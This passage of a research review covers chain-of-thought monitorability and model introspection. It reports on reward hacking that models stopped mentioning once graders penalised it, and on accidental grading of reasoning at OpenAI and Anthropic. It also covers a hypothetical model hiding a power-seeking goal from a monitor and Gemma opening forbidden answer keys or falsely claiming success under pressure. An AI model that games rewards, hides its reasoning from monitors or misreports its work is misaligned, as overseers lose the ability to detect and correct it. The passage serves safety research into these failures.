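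If those features track the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks rose from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones fell only from 89 to 80. The 61 per cent drop in hacking terms therefore exaggerates the decline in what the monitor could detect, probably because reasoning that still mentioned a hack used fewer such terms. Almost two thirds of the hacks remained visible, compared with almost none in OpenAI's penalised run.

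Google also examined a comparable run in which the grader could not see the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that letting the grader see the reasoning caused the decline in the other run. The increase in hacking is harder to attribute, because hacking also increased in OpenAI's baseline run. Nobody penalised the reasoning in that run, and hacking increased because it earned reward.

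### Accidental grading at OpenAI

While training several released models, OpenAI accidentally put pressure on their reasoning by letting some of its graders, which are language models that score responses, read it. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5 per cent of responses. OpenAI found the problem with a system it had built to scan past training runs for such errors, and investigated whether the models had become harder to monitor.

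OpenAI found no clear sign that they had. Seeing the reasoning made no easily measurable difference to the graders' scores, and a general measure of monitorability stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI also repeated the training of another model, GPT-5.4 Instant, without the error and got the same monitorability score, but it didn't do so for GPT-5.4 Thinking. In separate experiments, OpenAI deliberately applied pressure to features of the reasoning, such as how confident it sounded. The amounts of training tested were not enough to change those features, even though all but one of the experiments used more affected samples than any of the released models had.

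Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with OpenAI's conclusion. Its author, whose organisation studies how to control AI systems, estimates that the evidence removes about 80 per cent of the concern the accident would otherwise raise. The remaining concern is that the checks could miss a rare but important effect.

The review describes a hypothetical case in which the model mentions a power-seeking goal in 0.1 per cent of the responses that the affected grader sees, and the grader lowers the score only for those. That would be 15 responses per million in the whole run (the review's own figure is ten times too high), but training could still teach the model to stop mentioning such goals. A general monitorability score would not change, because the rest of the reasoning would be the same. The author puts the probability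 that something like this happened at about 3 per cent, and adds that the reasoning would probably still reveal an attempt to do damage. The main loss would be early evidence that the model had the goal.

Comparing the graders' scores has a similar weakness. OpenAI compared the effect of letting the grader see the reasoning with the effect of slightly changing its instructions. If graders with slightly different instructions disagree 3 per cent of the time, this comparison can't detect a 1 per cent effect. An effect that small might still matter because production training is so large. In the review's example, a training run uses ten trillion tokens. If 1.5 per cent of them went to the affected grader and seeing the reasoning changed 1 per cent of its scores, 1.5 billion tokens would still be under pressure. Most published experiments on the question probably used fewer tokens than that.

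The review suggests measuring how much of the variation in reward comes from the grader's access to the reasoning, and running the deliberate-pressure experiments on rarer statements, such as admissions of misaligned goals. The finding that training didn't affect how confident the reasoning sounded is weak evidence about such statements, because different features of the reasoning may change at very different speeds.

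### Exposure at Anthropic

A technical error at Anthropic affected a larger share of training. It let the reward code see the model's reasoning in about 8 per cent of reinforcement learning episodes, according to the company's April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview. The affected episodes involved only graphical interface use, office tasks and a small set of science and engineering problems. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic doesn't know whether it significantly changed how the models reason, but thinks it may have affected their ability to keep secrets or to reason without writing their reasoning down.

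The company also reports that on mathematics problems, replacing the model's reasoning with a paraphrase didn't reduce its accuracy. This suggests the model wasn't relying on meanings hidden in the exact wording. But a model could pass this test and still leave out an inconvenient fact, which is the failure the penalty experiments found.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticises the company for letting this happen more than once. An earlier error had exposed the reasoning of Opus 4.6 in less than 0.01 per cent of samples, mostly near the end of training. Redwood Research estimates that auditing 100 random inputs to the reward code would probably have caught the larger error. That error affected 8 per cent of episodes, so the chance of 100 random samples missing it is 0.92^100, or about 1 in 4,000. The same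 audit would have had at most a 1 per cent chance of catching the earlier error. A more sensitive check would be to alter only the reasoning in many responses and see whether the reward changes.

Redwood Research also doubts that the accidents are the main pressure on the reasoning of Anthropic's models. One Redwood author thinks these models write down less of their thinking than OpenAI's do, and suspects that ordinary training on outputs is largely responsible, because reasoning and output are not sharply distinct in these models. That would be large-scale feedback spillover. This is an informed guess, since nobody outside the company can compare the models with versions trained without the error.

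### What separates the cases

One difference is the strength of the penalty. OpenAI's experiment withheld the entire reward whenever the monitor found anything, whereas its production graders saw only a small share of responses and barely changed their scores. In the earlier example with three strategies, the penalty of 1.5 points divided the ratio of announced to silent cheating by e^1.5, or about 4.5, at each step. If the grader instead saw 1.5 per cent of responses and took off a tenth of a point for a mention in 1 per cent of those, the average penalty would be 0.000015 points, and dividing the ratio by 4.5 would take 100,000 steps.

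That calculation treats the effect as proportional to the pressure, an assumption Redwood Research also makes for lack of better evidence. On that assumption, a pressure too weak to detect in one batch can add up over a long run, which explains how OpenAI could find no measurable change and why the length of training matters. Baker and colleagues saw only benefits from their much stronger penalty until about a quarter of the way through training. In UK AISI's experiment, a KL term that contributed only about 2 to 3 per cent of the training loss removed most mentions of hacking in Olmo, which is another reason not to dismiss weak pressures.

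The other main difference is whether cheating still earns reward when the model doesn't mention it. It did in the OpenAI and Google runs, and in UK AISI's environment almost nothing else earned reward. Byrnes's argument about penalties for being caught also applies under this condition. Anthropic tried to avoid it when it added training environments to discourage Mythos Preview from, among other things, giving itself permissions it hadn't received. These environments reward the model only for avoiding the behaviour, not for finishing the task, so doing it covertly earns no more than doing it openly. Anthropic hasn't published a comparison that isolates their effect.

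*Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* offers a more general rule, which UK AISI summarises. It splits the reward into a part for the output and a part for the reasoning:

R = R_out + R_cot

The reward on reasoning (R_cot) and the reward on output (R_out) conflict if reasoning that scores well on R_cot can't describe the computation that scores well on R_out. A penalty for mentioning a hack that the tests reward creates this conflict, and the framework predicts that the reasoning will become less informative. Other rewards on reasoning are orthogonal to the output reward or aligned with it, and should do less harm. UK AISI's deduction for mismatched reasoning is aligned, since it made the model mention its hacks more. The framework implies that removing the reward for cheating would remove the conflict, even if the penalty on the reasoning stayed.

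A conflict has the largest effect on hacks that the model can carry out without writing about them. In UK AISI's tests on environments with known flaws, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini could almost always come up with the exploit without any written reasoning. If a hack requires a written plan, penalising the plan should also make the hack less likely to succeed. This may partly explain why OpenAI's penalised agent cheated less than the baseline, though Baker and colleagues didn't test it. No published experiment has varied penalty strength, the reward for cheating and the length of training separately on one model, so their relative importance is unknown.

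## Whether training removes an internal state or the statement of it

When a model denies special-casing, a reviewer can check the code it wrote, but there is usually no similar way to check a denial of an internal state. Researchers can test such denials by putting a known state into the network and then asking the model about it.

### Concept injection

Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used this method on several versions of Claude. To represent a concept such as bread, Lindsey recorded the model's activations at one layer in response to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activations for other words. The test adds the resulting vector v, multiplied by a strength α, to the activations h at that layer:

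h′ = h + α v

The prompt tells the model that a researcher will inject a "thought" in half of the trials, then asks whether it detects one and what the thought is about. Trials with no injection measure how often the model falsely reports one. A response counts as a success only if it is coherent, reports an injected thought and then names the right concept. If the name came first, the model could have written "bread" because of the injection and then inferred the injection from its own text.

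Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials at the best injection layer and strength. None of the production models raised a false alarm in 100 control trials. The injections also didn't make Opus 4.1 answer yes more often to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no. In some failed trials the injection still affected the text. With "ocean" injected, for example, the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm. The test shows only whether a report depends on the state it describes, and Lindsey advises against drawing strong conclusions about consciousness from it.

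Some older production models were reluctant to take part. Lindsey also tested versions that Anthropic had trained from the same pretrained models to avoid refusals. Some of these did better than the production versions, while others often raised false alarms. Their training also put less emphasis on honesty and harmlessness, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of refusal. In the base models, correct reports never outnumbered false alarms.

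### Removing the refusal direction

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the role of refusal more directly in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* by removing the refusal direction from Gemma3-27B. Arditi and colleagues had found that this direction controls whether chat models decline harmful requests.

| Result in Gemma3-27B | Original model | Refusal direction removed |
|---|---|---|
| Reports an injection when there is one | 10.8% | 63.8% |
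| Reports the injection and names the concept | 4.6% | 24.1% |
| Reports an injection when there is none | 0% | 7.3% |

If half the trials contain an injection, about 90 per cent of the edited model's positive reports are correct. Nobody had trained it on injections, so the original model must have carried usable evidence of many injections that it denied. Removing a random direction of the same size had no such benefit in most settings. Four other models also improved, but by widely varying amounts. In OLMo-3.1-32B, the average improvement at the same injection strength was negligible.

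Macar and colleagues also used DPO to train five models against the standard denial of having internal states such as emotions, with about 1,000 pairs of answers. In one set of pairs, the chosen answers affirmed having such states and the rejected answers gave the denial. In another, the chosen answers claimed only to have something that plays a similar role to a human feeling. At the lower injection strength, training on the first set improved detection in four of the five models, and training on the second improved it in all five. False alarms stayed near zero.

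Training on pairs that favoured emotional wording led to many more false alarms, so a more expressive style doesn't explain the improvement. Supervised training on the same data didn't reproduce the improvement, and often made models claim injections indiscriminately. In the successful runs, training penalised a denial, and the models' reports about a separate matter became more accurate.

### How preference training can build a report

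Macar and colleagues used published copies of OLMo-3.1-32B from each stage of its training to see when the ability to detect injections appeared. The base model and the version after supervised fine-tuning both raised many false alarms and could not distinguish injection trials from controls. The version after DPO was the first to detect injections at a moderate rate with almost no false alarms.

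To find out which part of DPO was responsible, the researchers trained the supervised version further in several ways, using 5,000 preference pairs on general topics. The table shows the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, in percentage points. A negative number means the model reported injections more often when there were none than when there were some.

| Further training | Detection minus false alarms |
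|---|---|
| None | −11.5 |
| Standard DPO | +14.4 |
| DPO without a reference model | +12.8 |
| A different contrastive loss with a KL term | +14.3 |
| DPO with chosen and rejected answers randomly swapped | +0.6 |
| DPO with every pair reversed | −21.8 |
| Imitation of chosen answers | −13.5 |
| Imitation of chosen answers with a KL term | −15.6 |
| Imitation of rejected answers | −16.2 |

The ability therefore required the contrast between a better and a worse answer, but not the reference model. The subject of the pairs mattered less. DPO reached +14.9 on multilingual data alone, +8.3 on code alone, and +11.5 with only the safety data left out. But none of the runs used penalties alone, so the experiment doesn't show whether the rejected answers could have produced the ability without the chosen ones. DPO also explains only part of the ability in Gemma. It reached at most +4.6 when applied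 to Gemma's base model, compared with +38.2 for the official chat model.

Macar and colleagues then traced part of the mechanism in Gemma. Some features in the later layers, which they call gates, promote the answer "No" by default. An injected concept activates many features in the layers just after the injection, and these suppress the gates. When the researchers reset the main gates to their values without an injection, detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent.

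The information about the concept mostly survived resetting the gates. To measure it, the researchers started the model's answer with a statement that it had detected a thought and let the model complete the sentence. With the gates reset, the model still named the right concept 46.2 per cent of the time, compared with 57.7 per cent before. The model had largely stopped reporting the state, although it could still use that state.

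The gate pattern was much weaker in Gemma's base model, so later training seems to have developed it. It remained after the researchers removed the refusal direction, so it is not just a form of refusal. The base model reported injections in 42.3 per cent of control trials, about as often as in trials with real injections, so its "yes" carried no information. Training made a "yes" informative by making "No" the default, but refusal training seems to have suppressed many correct "yes" answers.

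### Signals that fade near the output

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, looked inside Qwen2.5-Coder-32B for evidence of an injection that the model did not report. They injected a concept while the model processed the first part of a conversation, then stopped the injection and asked about it. The text of that first part was fixed in advance, so the model could not infer the injection from a strange answer of its own. By the time of the question, the injection could affect the model's activations only through what it had stored from the earlier text.

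With a plain question, injecting the concept raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2 to 0.3 per cent. The researchers then passed the activations of earlier layers straight to the output layer to see which answer was more probable at each layer. Although they had injected the concept in layers 21 to 42, a difference between injected and control trials appeared only around layer 48. The difference was largest around layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" approached 100 per cent after an injection. The probability dropped sharply in the last two or three of the 64 layers.

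Pearson-Vogel and colleagues offer three explanations for the drop, none of which they tested directly:

- Training on human feedback may have taught the model that claims to unusual abilities receive a penalty.
- The model may have learned in pretraining that such claims are unlikely, because text rarely describes AI assistants that can introspect.
- The question may be so unlike the training data that the model falls back on "no".

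Only the first explanation involves a penalty. The Gemma results give it some support, but the most direct test would be to repeat the Qwen experiment on the base model and see whether the signal still fades.

Changing the prompt could recover much of the missing report. When the researchers added a document explaining how a language model might access its earlier activations, the probability of "yes" rose to 39.9 per cent after an injection, compared with 0.8 per cent without an injection. The same document reduced accuracy in Llama-3.3-70B from 75.2 to 37.9 per cent, so it doesn't help every model. Asking Qwen a vaguer question, whether any concept seemed particularly salient, also worked well. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest that this question may avoid triggering a learned denial, but a model could also answer it simply because the injected concept was still influencing its text.

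If refusal hides a report without removing the state behind it, refusal and that state should be at least partly separate inside the network. Dadfar (2026), in *When Models Examine Themselves*, compared activations at the word "glint" when Llama 3.1 was describing its own processing and when it was describing light on a lake. The difference between the average activations in the two contexts gave a direction for self-examination, which was nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction (cosine similarity 0.063). Adding the self-examination direction to the activations made the model use more introspective vocabulary, but it still refused all three harmful requests in the test.

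The refusal and self-examination directions are nearly perpendicular at that layer, so removing the first would barely change the second. Macar and colleagues similarly found that in Gemma, the direction separating concepts the model detected from those it missed had a cosine similarity of −0.09 with refusal. But most pairs of unrelated directions in large networks are almost perpendicular, and later layers can still combine two perpendicular signals. Dadfar's steering experiment also measured how much introspective language the model produced, not whether it was accurate. Three harmful requests are too few to show that refusal was unaffected.

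### States that models do not report

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) added trials in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept but the researchers injected nothing. Four open models often classified these as injections, even when the instructions explained the difference. A model that correctly answers "yes" may therefore detect that something is unusual without representing that someone has altered its activations. If so, removing the refusal direction restores a report of an anomaly, which still depends on the internal state but describes it less precisely.

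Removing a denial may also fail to restore any accurate report. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen2.5 models (7B and 32B) by injecting a direction that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear, sadness and similar topics. Because an injection can change what a model writes, Ferrara also showed each model its own altered answers with no injection, to see how much it could infer from the text alone.

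The models almost never named pain, whether or not the injection continued during the question, except at high doses that also distorted their judgements of other people's text. The 32-billion-parameter model never named it in 2,880 steered trials. Yet a probe at the point where the report began distinguished pain from sadness with at least 98 per cent accuracy. The injection also affected behaviour. Given a choice between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, the largest model deleted the photographs in 80 to 83 per cent of trials when the pain direction was injected, compared with 16 to 29 per cent for the sadness direction.

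Ferrara also tested a version of the smaller Qwen model with added weights that reduced its trained denial of feelings. Under one wording, it described the change as a pattern with no emotional character in 90 to 96 per cent of trials, including those with no injection. This answer replaced the denial but was no more accurate. When Ferrara instead trained the smaller models to report the injected state, they reported it correctly on every held-out task. The models could therefore express the information in their output, but without this training they had no working connection between the state and the report.

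These results don't contradict those from Gemma, because the models, injected states and methods of removing the denial were different. But they do show that the absence of a report is weak evidence that training suppressed one. The model may never have learned to report the state, in which case removing the penalty's effects would not restore a report.

### Frustration that falls inside and out

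Concept injection uses artificial states, but some states arise in ordinary conversations. Gemma becomes increasingly self-critical when a user keeps rejecting its answers. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) used DPO to reduce this behaviour in Gemma-3-27B. They trained it on 280 pairs of replies to impossible number puzzles, each with a calm reply as the chosen one and a reply that expressed frustration as the rejected one. Across a wider set of tests, the share of highly frustrated replies fell from 35 to 0.3 per cent. Supervised training on calm replies had failed to reduce it.

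This training came close to penalizing the statement of a state, but the internal signs of negative emotion also fell. Soligo and colleagues measured these signs from activations in the middle layers, and the difference remained when they compared the models on the same highly frustrated replies. Training only layers 30 to 35 worked almost as well as training the whole network, while training only layers from 40 onwards did not work. If the training had only needed to block emotional words near the output, the later layers might have been enough.

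When Soligo and colleagues supplied most of an extremely frustrated reply, the trained model continued it with high frustration 38 per cent of the time, about as often as the base model. Training had made the model much less likely to enter such a state but hadn't taught it to recover from one. They warn that in more capable models, similar training could hide an emotion-like state that continues to affect behaviour.

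Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, also measured behaviour. Gemma received seven rejections or seven neutral replies and then had a chance to misbehave, for instance by opening a forbidden answer key or claiming to have solved an impossible puzzle. Rejection raised the misbehaviour rate from 49 to 65 per cent. The researchers then fine-tuned copies of the model. Some learned from narrated solutions to maths problems, with or without extra practice at finding and fixing errors. One received character training towards a joyful persona, and another learned from documents that presented failure differently. None of this training specifically penalised expressions of frustration.

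A model that writes calmly has calmer text in its context later in the conversation, which could by itself lower its probe readings. Jhaveri and colleagues therefore gave every model the same conversations, in which the original model had faced seven rejections. The table shows how each fine-tuned model's next reply differed from the original model's, with probe readings in standard deviations and written frustration on a scale from 0 to 10.

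| Fine-tuning | Frustration probe | Desperation probe | Written frustration | Misbehaviour, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm narration with error practice | −0.42 | −0.25 | −1.47 | −18.5 |
| Neutral narration with error practice | −0.31 | −0.28 | −0.68 | −16.3 |
| Calm narration only | −0.32 | −0.15 | −0.77 | −11.7 |
| Character training | −0.66 | −0.37 | −2.02 | −29.2 |
| Documents about failure | −1.07 | −0.43 | −1.19 | −39.1 |

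Rejection raised the original model's frustration and desperation probe readings by 1.21 and 1.42 standard deviations, so most of the fine-tuned models reversed only part of that increase. Written frustration, the probe readings and misbehaviour all fell, which is evidence that training changed more than the wording. But they did not fall in proportion, as character training reduced written frustration most, while the documents about failure had the largest effect on the probe readings and misbehaviour. In a separate analysis, a rise of one standard deviation in either probe reading increased the odds of misbehaviour by about 31 per cent, whereas written frustration did not predict it.

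The fine-tuned models also misbehaved less after neutral conversations, so most of the improvement was not specific to rejection. Only character training and the documents reduced the extra misbehaviour that followed rejection, and both made the model worse at correcting errors. Pushing the original model's activations slightly towards desperation didn't increase misbehaviour, so the probes may measure something that accompanies the behaviour without causing it. All the results come from one model, and the researchers trained several of the versions only once.

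Soligo and colleagues penalised frustrated replies but didn't test whether rule-breaking fell along with the internal readings. Jhaveri and colleagues did test rule-breaking, but without that penalty. Running their tests on a model trained with the penalty would show whether penalising only the statement of frustration changes the internal state enough to change what the model does.
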